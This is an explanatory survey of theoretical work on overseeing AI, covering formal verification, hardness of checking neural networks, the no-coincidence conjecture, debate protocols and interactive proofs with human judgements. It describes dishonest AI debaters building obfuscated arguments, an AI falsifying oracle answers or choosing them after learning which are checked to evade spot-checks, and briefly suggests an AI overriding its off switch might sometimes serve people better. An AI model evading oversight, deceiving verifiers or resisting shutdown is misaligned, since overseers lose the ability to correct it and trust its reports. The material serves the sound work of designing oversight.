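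Their main example is stopping. A single pass through a neural network always stops, because the network has a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, a verifier could run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output, so the question is decidable. But the check is infeasible in practice, since even a 28 × 28 greyscale image has 6,272 bits. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge alongside the network and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then passes the judge on every input without exhaustive testing.

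An AI agent calls its network in a loop. If the loop never ends, the judge may never get a final output to assess. A limit on the total number of steps solves this. Melo and colleagues suggest a scale of about 2^80. A computer that handled 10^18 cases a second would get through that many in two weeks.

Whether a program stops matters less for safety than the title of Melo and colleagues' paper implies. Engineers can prove properties of an operating system that is meant to run indefinitely, and a program that stops after one second can do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that decidability doesn't make an AI aligned and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that assesses each output separately could also approve every step of a harmful plan.

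### Verified software

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. They argued that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They said a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as its input.

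But it is still possible to prove properties of particular programs written in a Turing-complete language. C is Turing-complete, and seL4, an operating-system kernel written in C, has a formal proof that it meets its specification. The obstacle was the effort required, which *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of program.

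AI has greatly reduced the work that formal verification requires. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of random inputs to check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far too many to test individually.

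The work took a few weeks. It produced 180 million lines of proofs, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted them all. Claude couldn't prove every theorem it attempted, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the failed cases as well.

These theorems establish much less than the proof for seL4, because a library that never crashes can still return wrong results. They also assume a single-threaded program and rely on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. The security company Zellic believes this is the first such proof published.

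As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude formalize the code of a toolkit for building AI agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but note that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from the claim that a system is "formally verified", since people use the term to mean many different things.

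All of this concerns ordinary programs, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model. But people can put verified software around an AI that they can't verify. Engineers can prove that a kernel never lets a program write outside its allotted memory. Because the proof is about the kernel, it covers every program the kernel runs, including a superintelligent one and any that nobody can prove will halt or run forever. Containment in this narrower sense is therefore possible despite the halting problem. An AI could still do harm through channels the kernel leaves open, for example by persuading the people who read its output. Containment also depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes.

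### Checking a neural network

For a single pass through a network with inputs of fixed size, the obstacle is hardness. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a given network produce an output that meets a given condition. An overseer would choose a condition that describes bad outputs.

Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT to networks of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of its inputs. A short version of the reduction gives each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The condition "w, or x, or not y" becomes

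1 − max(0, y − w − x),

which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. To rule out fractional inputs, the network also computes

max(0, x − 1/2) + max(0, 1/2 − x)

for each input x. This reaches its maximum, 1/2, only when x is 0 or 1. The network then adds everything up. With n variables and m conditions, the output can reach m + n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 427 conditions needs only 627 ReLU units, so a network can be quite small and still be hard to check.

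A bad input is a short proof that the network can misbehave. The overseer usually wants to show that no bad input exists, but if NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. This is a worst-case result, though, and a trained network may be much easier to analyse than the networks in the reduction, which encode logical formulas.

Verifiers do succeed on some trained networks. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on experimental networks for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Each unit is either active or inactive, which gives up to 2^300 combinations, but Reluplex had to consider the two cases separately for only some of the units. Later tools calculate upper and lower bounds on every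 unit's output over the whole range of inputs, and split a unit into cases only where the bounds are too loose. By the mid-2020s the best of them, such as α,β-CROWN, could handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. They typically proved that small changes to an image's pixels would not change the label the classifier gave it.

The largest language models have at least tens of thousands of times as many parameters. Their size is one problem, and specifying what to check is another. "The network advises a strong right turn" is a simple condition on a few numbers, but "the answer is harmful" is as hard to state formally as "this is a good plan".

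Cryptographers have argued that, under standard hardness assumptions, some kinds of model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test would find. Such a result shows that these models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that other researchers have found technical problems in an important paper on the subject.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

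If a network never misbehaves, there may be a reason that someone could find in its weights and write down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, look for such reasons. Paul Christiano, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, turned the question of whether these reasons always exist into a precise conjecture.

In Aaronson's version, a network takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers. An input is bad if all n outputs are negative. Suppose the weights are random and the signs of the outputs behave like independent coin flips. Each input is bad with probability 1/2^n, and there are 2^(2n) inputs, so the network should have about 2^n bad ones. For n = 10, that is about 1,024 bad inputs among roughly a million, and the probability of having none is around 1 in 10^445. A network with no bad inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence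 unless something about its weights explained it.

The no-coincidence conjecture is that a short, checkable explanation always exists. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time test V that takes a network C and a proposed explanation π, such that:

- for every C with no bad inputs, some short π makes V accept;
- for at least 99% of networks with random weights, no π makes V accept.

V can wrongly accept networks that have bad inputs but aren't random. For instance, it could accept every network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, whether or not the formula has a solution. The conjecture is therefore compatible with NP ≠ coNP, even though it implies that every network without bad inputs has a certificate.

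Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that when a network has this unlikely property, the reason may by default be completely inscrutable. But he values the question because it has a definite answer, and either answer would tell us something new about the prospects for interpretability. If the conjecture is true, every such coincidence has a short explanation, though finding it could still take far too long. If it is false, some networks behave well for no reason that interpretability researchers could ever write down briefly and check.

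Christiano first posed the question for random reversible circuits, because random neural networks raise a technical difficulty. With some types of artificial neuron, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so its outputs don't resemble coin flips. Aaronson and John Dunbar found that in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated only if the neuron's response averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU units don't meet this condition because their output is never negative. Subtracting their average output of about 0.4 fixes this, but the conjecture itself remains open.

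### Agreeing about many objectives

Computational hardness would not obstruct an overseer with unlimited computing power, but communication still might. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies N agents, some human and some AI, that have to agree about M tasks. For each task, they estimate a quantity that depends on the state of the world, such as how good an outcome is. The agents start with different information and possibly different prior beliefs. They exchange messages until, on every task, their estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. Because the agents are honest and perfectly rational, Nayebi presents the amount of communication they need as a minimum for less ideal conditions.

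Nayebi's lower bound is that, for some choice of tasks, every protocol needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

The proof starts with one task and two agents, such as a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Each holds a random n-bit number, and they must agree to within ε on the sum of the two numbers divided by 2^(n+1), with a chance of failure below δ. If Rob sends t bits, Alice can distinguish at most 2^t groups of possible values for his number. She can make only one estimate per group, which will be close enough for few of the values in it. Nayebi shows that the chance of agreement is at most 2ε × 2^t. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this chance must exceed 95%, so Rob must send at least nine bits. M separate tasks of this kind require M times as many bits.

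Nayebi extends this to N agents by multiplying by the number of pairs, which is where N² comes from. This step is mistaken, because one message can serve many pairs. In the same example, all the agents could send their rounded numbers to a coordinator, who would send back the rounded total. For 1,000 agents this takes about 40,000 bits, compared with 4.5 million at nine bits per pair. The number of bits in this example therefore grows only slightly faster than N.

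The amount of communication required still grows with M, but modestly. At nine bits each, a million objectives take about 1.1 megabytes. Nayebi notes that communication becomes impractical only if the number of distinct objectives is exponentially large. The theorem also shows only that some tasks require this much communication, and human values may have far more structure than a collection of unrelated random numbers.

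Nayebi's upper bound looks more alarming. For one task and two agents it is proportional to

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe a state, D is 2^1,000. But an upper bound gives a number of messages that is always enough, and a particular task may need far fewer. Alice and Rob's task has 2^(2n) states, yet a few bytes are enough however large n is. The D term is the cost of reconciling different prior beliefs. Aaronson had already shown that two agents with the same prior can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D at all. In a later talk, Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, presents lower bounds that do grow with D, but these apply to restricted types of protocol or to agents with limited computing power.

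Reliable oversight may not require this kind of agreement. A person can check a formal proof or a satisfying assignment without sharing the AI's estimates of anything else. Agreement also wouldn't be enough if the AI misreported its estimates, a possibility the model excludes because its agents are honest.

Nayebi concludes from the bounds that trying to align an AI with all human values won't work, and proposes a short list of objectives in strict order of priority. The AI should first defer to a human who wants to shut it down, then keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and only then pursue its task. With five objectives, the lower bound is negligible. But Nayebi's argument that such an AI benefits people assumes the person in charge of the switch is vigilant. If that person is careless, an AI that overrides the switch could sometimes serve people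 better than one that obeys it.

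## Whether an honest AI can afford to prove its case

Debate protects a judge only if the debater who is right can find the winning moves. The 2018 theorem assumes this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. In a quantified formula with 100 variables, choosing a winning first move may require searching up to 2^100 possible endings. In the debate about the primes below 2^1,000, Alice can make up a false count instantly, but Bob has to work out which half she miscounted, which would take him roughly 2^500 steps even with the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite.

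Limited computing power can therefore hurt the honest debater much more than the dishonest one. If arguing honestly takes exponential time and lying doesn't, no real model can carry out the honest strategy, so training can't reward it.

### Debate between AIs with limited time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by three researchers then at Google DeepMind, defines a kind of debate that limits how much computation an honest debater needs. In a doubly-efficient debate, the debater with the right answer can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the judge needs much less time than either debater. Some steps may depend on human judgement, such as whether a sentence is ambiguous. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict these judgements. Only the judge asks real people, and the theorems limit how often.

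Suppose that a task takes T steps to carry out under a fixed set of instructions, and that Alice claims the result is "yes". The first protocol works by halving:

1. Alice states exactly where the work stands halfway through.
2. Bob says whether her mistake comes before or after that point.
3. They repeat this for the half that Bob chose, until only one step is left.
4. The judge checks that step and asks a person if it depends on human judgement.

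A task of a million steps takes 20 rounds of halving. Bob can always pick the correct half, because he can follow the same instructions and see where his results differ from Alice's. Halving also works for problems in PSPACE, but those computations may have exponentially many steps, too many for either debater to follow from start to finish.

In a simpler protocol, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that one. This needs cross-examination, which here means the judge may read selected parts of the debate and question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other.

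The table gives the resources required, leaving out constant factors. S is the memory the task needs, l is the length of one question to a person, and K measures how strongly the result depends on small changes in people's answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Written steps with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
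| The same, when people's answers vary | K² × T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The motivating example is an AI that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying experts to read each draft in full would make training far too expensive. Suppose a contract has 10,000 sentences, and Alice, the AI that drafted it, gives 20 lines of reasoning for each. Bob, another AI, goes through all 200,000 lines and objects to one, saying that Alice overlooked a comma that changes who has to pay. A lawyer reads that line and the sentence it is about, and decides who is right. A contract ten times as long would mean about ten times as much work for the AIs but no more for the lawyer. However, each line has to be short enough to judge by itself. If two distant clauses might conflict, Alice's reasoning must include a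 line that compares them.

People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol has Alice state probabilities. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

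The number of raters in this version doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it is large. When K is 1, changing the probability of each human answer by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final result by less than one point. Even then, with the constants in the published proof, the judge needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A more careful proof would presumably show that far fewer are enough. For some tasks K grows in proportion to T, and the saving disappears once K reaches about the square root of T.

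All these theorems require an argument short enough for the AIs to write out or work through in full. If Alice also has to find the solution, such as a plan, the time limit applies only once she has it, so the theorems don't cover the time she spends finding it. An AI may also know something for reasons that it can't spell out at a feasible length. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* compares this to human experts, who are often right to be 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

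### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Alice could save time by giving only an outline and expanding whichever part Bob disputes. Researchers originally hoped debate would work this way, with the judge seeing a tiny part of an argument too large for anyone to write out. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can defeat it. Alice makes an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

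One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding the two primes is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers. Alice claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two claims, that there are none below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. The smaller prime is below 2^1,024, so about 1,024 halvings lead to a single candidate, which the judge can check with one division. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10^308.

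Bob's difficulty is computational, and he would face it even with a perfectly fair judge who ignores rhetoric and does every division correctly. If Bob had a quick way to choose the right half every time, his choices would lead him to the factor in about 1,024 rounds, so a reliable winning strategy would also be a fast method of factoring. Better training in argument can't give him such a strategy unless factoring is easier than people think.

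Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work in practice, because Bob can explain to the judge that finding a factor is much harder than running the test. But they also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim. In slightly simplified form, Alice defends a claim X by choosing a statement P that is as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then asserts both "P implies X" and "if P implies X, then X". If both assertions are true, X follows. In logic, "P implies X" is false only if P is true and X is false, so the possibilities are:

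| X | P | "P implies X" | "If P implies X, then X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | **False** | True |
| False | False | True | **False** |

If X is false, exactly one assertion is false, and which one depends on P. Alice can defend each assertion in the same way, with a new P each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. Finding it requires answering ten questions, each a coin toss to both debaters. Bob can say only that each assertion is 99.9% likely to be true. A judge checking assertions at random would have to check 973 to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

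An honest argument can look almost the same as an obfuscated one. Suppose Alice's 1,024 assertions are all true, and a dishonest Bob insists one of them is wrong but can't say which. In both debates, nearly every assertion the judge checks is correct. If the judge requires Bob to find the flaw, this favours the obfuscated argument, but rejecting long arguments whenever Bob has doubts penalizes the honest one.

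Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people about physics. As far as they could tell, every question they studied allowed an obfuscated argument, and they found no feature that reliably identified these arguments. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that debater can verify. For debaters that run in polynomial time, those are the problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker can use random numbers and may occasionally be wrong. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by staying within this limit, where the honest debater can go through the whole argument.

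### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that Bob shouldn't have to find the flaw at all. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and it is up to Alice to show that his probabilities are wrong. The rules are roughly as follows:

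1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability for each answer. Alice receives a small payment with the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a fixed number of subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
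4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's old one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

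Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so a debater caught late in the debate loses more than it could have gained in all the earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says 90% is too high. She could gain on average only by knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is.

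Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer and even the program's author may be unable to point to one. Under the new rules, the reviewer only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt.

### What the guarantee requires

The revised version of the paper proves two bounds on Alice's average score in a debate with d levels of subclaims:

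- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, she scores at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob holds her average score to at most c/ρ^(d + 1) + η, where c is the share of questions that she answers correctly.

Here η is an error that Bob can make smaller by using more computation, and ρ measures how stable the argument is. An Alice that is wrong on 20% of questions therefore scores about 20% less than an honest one, if η is small enough. These bounds concern averages, so they don't guarantee the right verdict in every debate.

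Stability matters because Bob can lie too. Suppose Alice's claim depends on nine subclaims, all of them true, and Bob wants to say that the claim is only 55% likely. If the claim needs all nine, he can give each a probability of 95% and say that no two fail together, so that the chances of failure add up to 45%. This lowers the claim's probability by 45 points using errors of only five points each, which are hard to punish. If the claim needs only a majority of the nine, it fails only when at least five subclaims fail together, so errors of five points each can lower its probability by at most nine points.

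The number ρ is the largest factor by which errors in the subclaims can grow on the way to the conclusion. It is 9 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. With ten levels (d = 10), that is about 360 debates if ρ is 1.8 and 3.5 billion if ρ is 9. Ordinary debate with a Bob that picks subclaims at random would need no more than 3.5 billion.

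The upper bound on Alice's score holds even when an argument is unstable, so the protocol still doesn't reward lies. It does become less useful, because Alice may be unable to earn a noticeable reward for a true answer, even if both debaters know it is true. Developers could at least see from her low score that training had failed.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the majority could support a false claim, so a developer who relies on this method needs some other reason to believe the evidence is independent.

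In a comment on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but objected that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Any argument that needs every step to be correct, such as a mathematical proof, is unstable because errors add up. Barnes also pointed out that a judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest ones, and the protocol does this only for stable arguments. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean and leaving the vaguer claims to debate. This seems sensible, since a proof checker can verify an argument that depends on a million steps.

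Bob's side of the guarantee is also weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof gives Bob a circuit whose size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the input. Each gate can consult Alice's own strategy. This is polynomial in n if q stays fixed, but for nine subclaims the factor q × 2^(3q) is already about 1.2 billion. It is an upper bound, and a real Bob might manage with much less.

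The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find this Bob. It builds his strategy by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers and correcting them, which would require exponential computation. Developers therefore have to hope that training finds something close to him. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that the agents in its experiments settled on degenerate strategies instead. Irving noted in the forum discussion that the approach assumes Bob knows what Alice knows, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, she could make arguments that he can't defend against.

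### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers only the judge's workload. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer when the honest side plays perfectly. The debate itself may be much longer, since unread bits don't count.

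The main tool is again cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s gates can solve the problem, and Alice claims the answer is "no".

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate whose output he says is wrong. If Alice's own final output is "yes", he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log s bits with logarithms to base 2. The judge then reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, which takes three more.

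A judge therefore never needs to read more than log s + 3 bits. In a circuit of about a million gates, it takes 20 bits to number each gate, so the judge reads at most 23 bits.

For harder problems, the AIs first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation the original judge would have used to decide it, and Bob points to one wrong gate in that computation. Because the original judge needs only polynomial time, the number of bits the new judge must read is at most proportional to log n for an input of n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems with this property are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of advice for the judge, fixed for each input size. In theory, a judge who reads only a few dozen bits can therefore decide the same problems as one who reads the whole debate.

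The bound can't get much lower. Each bit the judge reads can determine where to look next, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2^k different places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one, which requires reading at least log n bits. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the judge must read at least around 20 bits of the debate, however complex the problem is. The number guaranteed to be enough depends on the problem. If the original judge's computation took n² gates, where n is the length of the input, their method would require the judge to read 43 bits, which is still a tiny part of such a debate.

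These figures don't include the debaters' computation. The model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, but somebody still has to produce the long transcript and find the one gate that matters. For example, suppose Bob has to show that RSA-2048 isn't prime by giving its two factors. A circuit of fewer than 10 million gates can multiply them and compare the result with RSA-2048, so the judge would need to read at most 27 bits, which would take seconds. But Bob has to find the factors first, and that is as infeasible as it was in the obfuscated debate.

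For a task that the AIs can carry out in full, doubly-efficient debate shows that the judge can do little work while the honest strategy remains feasible to compute. For the rest of PSPACE, the new theorem limits only how much the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound survives when the debaters have limited computing power, and how the query count changes when the judge has to ask people about their values. A single yes or no from a lawyer may take an afternoon, far longer than reading one bit of a circuit.

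## Whether checking still works when answers depend on human judgement

In theory, debate and interactive proofs can both settle every problem in PSPACE. Debate needs a second AI that will expose the first one's lies, while an interactive proof needs only one AI and works even if that AI is trying to deceive the verifier. This makes interactive proofs look safer for tasks that someone can write out in full as a formula or a program, which the theorem behind them assumes. Many tasks that people want to oversee don't meet this condition, because they include questions such as whether a clause is ambiguous. Nobody can write out how people answer such questions, so a verifier can only ask people for the answers.

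In the theory, an oracle represents the person who answers questions, or the web or another database too large to read. A result relativizes if it stays true no matter which oracle the AI and the verifier can both query. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team's claim that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This rule of thumb has exceptions. For example, checking a Lean proof takes no human judgement once the statement is settled.

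### Where sumcheck breaks

Sumcheck, the protocol behind IP = PSPACE, lets a verifier check a huge sum by questioning an AI at random points. Suppose a contract has eight clauses, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. Let h(x1, x2, x3) be 1 if a lawyer would call clause x1x2x3 ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The AI claims that h adds up to 3 over the eight clauses.

The first rounds work as they do for any other sum. If the verifier's random numbers are 5, 7 and 9, it must then compute h(5, 7, 9) itself. This is easy when h is a formula such as x1·x2 + x3. But when h is the lawyer's judgement of a clause, the lawyer can't supply the value, because the contract has no clause (5, 7, 9).

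The verifier could extend h to other numbers by fitting a polynomial through its eight known values. The polynomial's value at (5, 7, 9) is a weighted sum of the lawyer's eight answers, and none of the weights is zero. Changing the answer about any one clause would therefore change the result, so the verifier would have to ask about all eight. With 2^20 clauses, it would need about a million answers, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save.

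Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that interactive proofs no longer cover all of PSPACE when both sides can query a random oracle, which gives each question a fixed but unpredictable answer. A cleverer protocol therefore can't make the theorem hold in general.

### What debate assumes

Debate does relativize. In the debate game for quantified formulas, the judge looks only at the true-or-false values the two players end up with. If a condition depends on whether a clause is ambiguous, the judge asks a lawyer about that clause. The rest of the proof stays the same, so debate still reaches all of PSPACE.

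Debate relies on three assumptions about the debaters, according to Chen and colleagues: both AIs have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. "Truthful" here means only that the AI argues for the right answer, which a dishonest AI might do in order to win. That incentive can fail if two copies of one model share a blind spot, or if both debaters prefer the same false answer, because the judge then hears no objection. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any AI.

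### When every answer counts

Dropping the second AI also has a drawback. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover method works efficiently for all computations that query a random oracle. For some computations of t steps, the verifier must query the oracle a number of times proportional to t, so it might as well do the whole computation itself. This holds however long the verifier questions the AI, and even if the verifier only needs protection against a cheating AI with limited computing power.

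The difficulty arises when changing any single human answer can change the output. Suppose the question is whether a contract of 10,000 clauses has an odd number that a lawyer would judge ambiguous. The true number is 412, so the answer is no. An AI arguing for yes picks one clause at random and pretends that the lawyer would answer differently about it. It otherwise behaves as an honest AI would if that were true, so its statements are consistent and further questioning reveals no contradiction. The verifier can catch the lie only by asking the lawyer about that one clause. Asking about 100 clauses gives it a 1% chance of doing so, and a two-in-three chance would require asking about roughly 6,700.

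A second AI makes this task easy. Alice lists her 10,000 answers, Bob names the false one, and the judge asks the lawyer a single question.

Unlike random oracles, people tend to give similar answers about similar clauses, so a method that exploited such regularities might need far fewer questions. Chen and colleagues prove this for one kind of regularity. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and the AI can't break certain cryptographic assumptions, the verifier needs only one query. But the oracle must then also answer at points like (5, 7, 9). A database can be extended to such points by fitting a polynomial to it, although calculating one value generally takes a pass through all the entries. Nobody can extend a lawyer's judgement in this way.

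### Computations that survive wrong answers

The other solution is to restrict the computation instead of the oracle. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. (If a wrong answer leads to a different follow-up question, a correct answer to the new question doesn't count as another error.) For example, if 6,000 of 10,000 reviewers say yes, 1,000 answers, or 10%, would have to change to erase the majority. In the odd-or-even question, changing any one answer changes the result.

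Robustness makes spot-checks work. If an AI reports a false output for a 1%-robust computation, more than 1% of the answers it relied on must be false. A random check misses the false answers at most 99% of the time, so the chance that 300 checks all miss them is at most

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of answers that are false and hardly at all on the total number of answers. If the same share is false, a computation with a billion answers needs about as many checks as one with a hundred thousand.

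| Share of answers that must be false | Checks for a 5% chance of missing them all | Checks for a one-in-a-trillion chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,750 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 27,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 276,000 |

The verifier must also check that the AI's list of answers leads to the output it reports. The older theory applies again here, because once the list answers every question, the remaining steps no longer involve an oracle and an ordinary interactive proof can check them.

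### Holding the AI to its answers

Spot-checks are worthless if the AI can choose its answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check. Suppose only 4,000 of the 10,000 reviewers said yes. To claim that most of them did, the AI has to falsify at least 1,001 answers. If it already knows which 300 the verifier will check, it can report those truthfully and falsify others. The AI must therefore commit to the whole list before the verifier chooses.

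Chen and colleagues use a hash tree so that the verifier doesn't have to read the AI's full list of answers, which would take too long for a very large computation. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and finding two texts with the same string should be infeasible. The AI hashes its answers, hashes the resulting strings in pairs, and continues until a single string remains, which it sends to the verifier. Later it can reveal any one of a million answers along with 20 other strings, which let the verifier check that the answer matches the string sent earlier. To change an answer afterwards, the AI would have to find two texts with the same string.

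The paper also gives a version without cryptography, in which the AI sends checksums of its answers. Many different lists of answers would fit the same checksum, but only one of them can be close to the true list. This protects the verifier even from an AI with unlimited computing power. For a given ε, the verifier's computing time now grows with the total number of answers, but the number of questions it asks people does not. If later questions depend on earlier answers, both the computing time and the number of questions to people grow with the number of such stages.

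### Rewinding the AI

Guan and colleagues get the same protection without checksums or hashing. Their idea relies on something that classical theory doesn't assume, which is that the overseer controls the computer the AI runs on. The overseer can save the AI's state and later restore it, and the AI then remembers nothing that happened in between. They call the resulting protocols rewindable interactive proofs. In outline, one works like this:

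1. The AI carries out the task and records every answer from the oracle and the result of every step. It encodes the record so that changing any part of it would change a sizeable share of the encoded text. It keeps this text to itself.
2. The verifier saves the AI's state.
3. The verifier asks for the symbol at one position in the text, restores the saved state, and asks for the symbol at another position.
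4. From the replies, and with some further help from the AI, the verifier checks that the record leads to the claimed output. It also recovers the recorded answers to a few randomly chosen questions.
5. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the output if any answer differs.

The AI answers each question without access to the verifier's earlier or later ones, so its reply can depend only on the position it is asked about. All its possible replies therefore form one fixed text, as if it had sent the whole record in advance.

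The main theorem concerns a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates that is ε-robust on the input in question. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it guarantees the following:

- An honest AI always convinces the verifier.
- A dishonest AI succeeds with a probability of at most 1/3, however much computing power it has.
- The verifier asks the oracle about 1/ε questions and computes for about n + m + 1/ε steps.
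- The honest AI needs about n + m + S + 1/ε steps, so for a large circuit a proof costs only a constant factor more than the computation itself.

For a 1%-robust circuit, the proof uses 180 spot-checks, which have at most a one-in-six chance of missing every false answer. The rest of the protocol adds at most another one-in-six chance of failure. Running the whole protocol 26 times, with the AI reset to its initial state before each run, brings the total risk of failure below one in a trillion.

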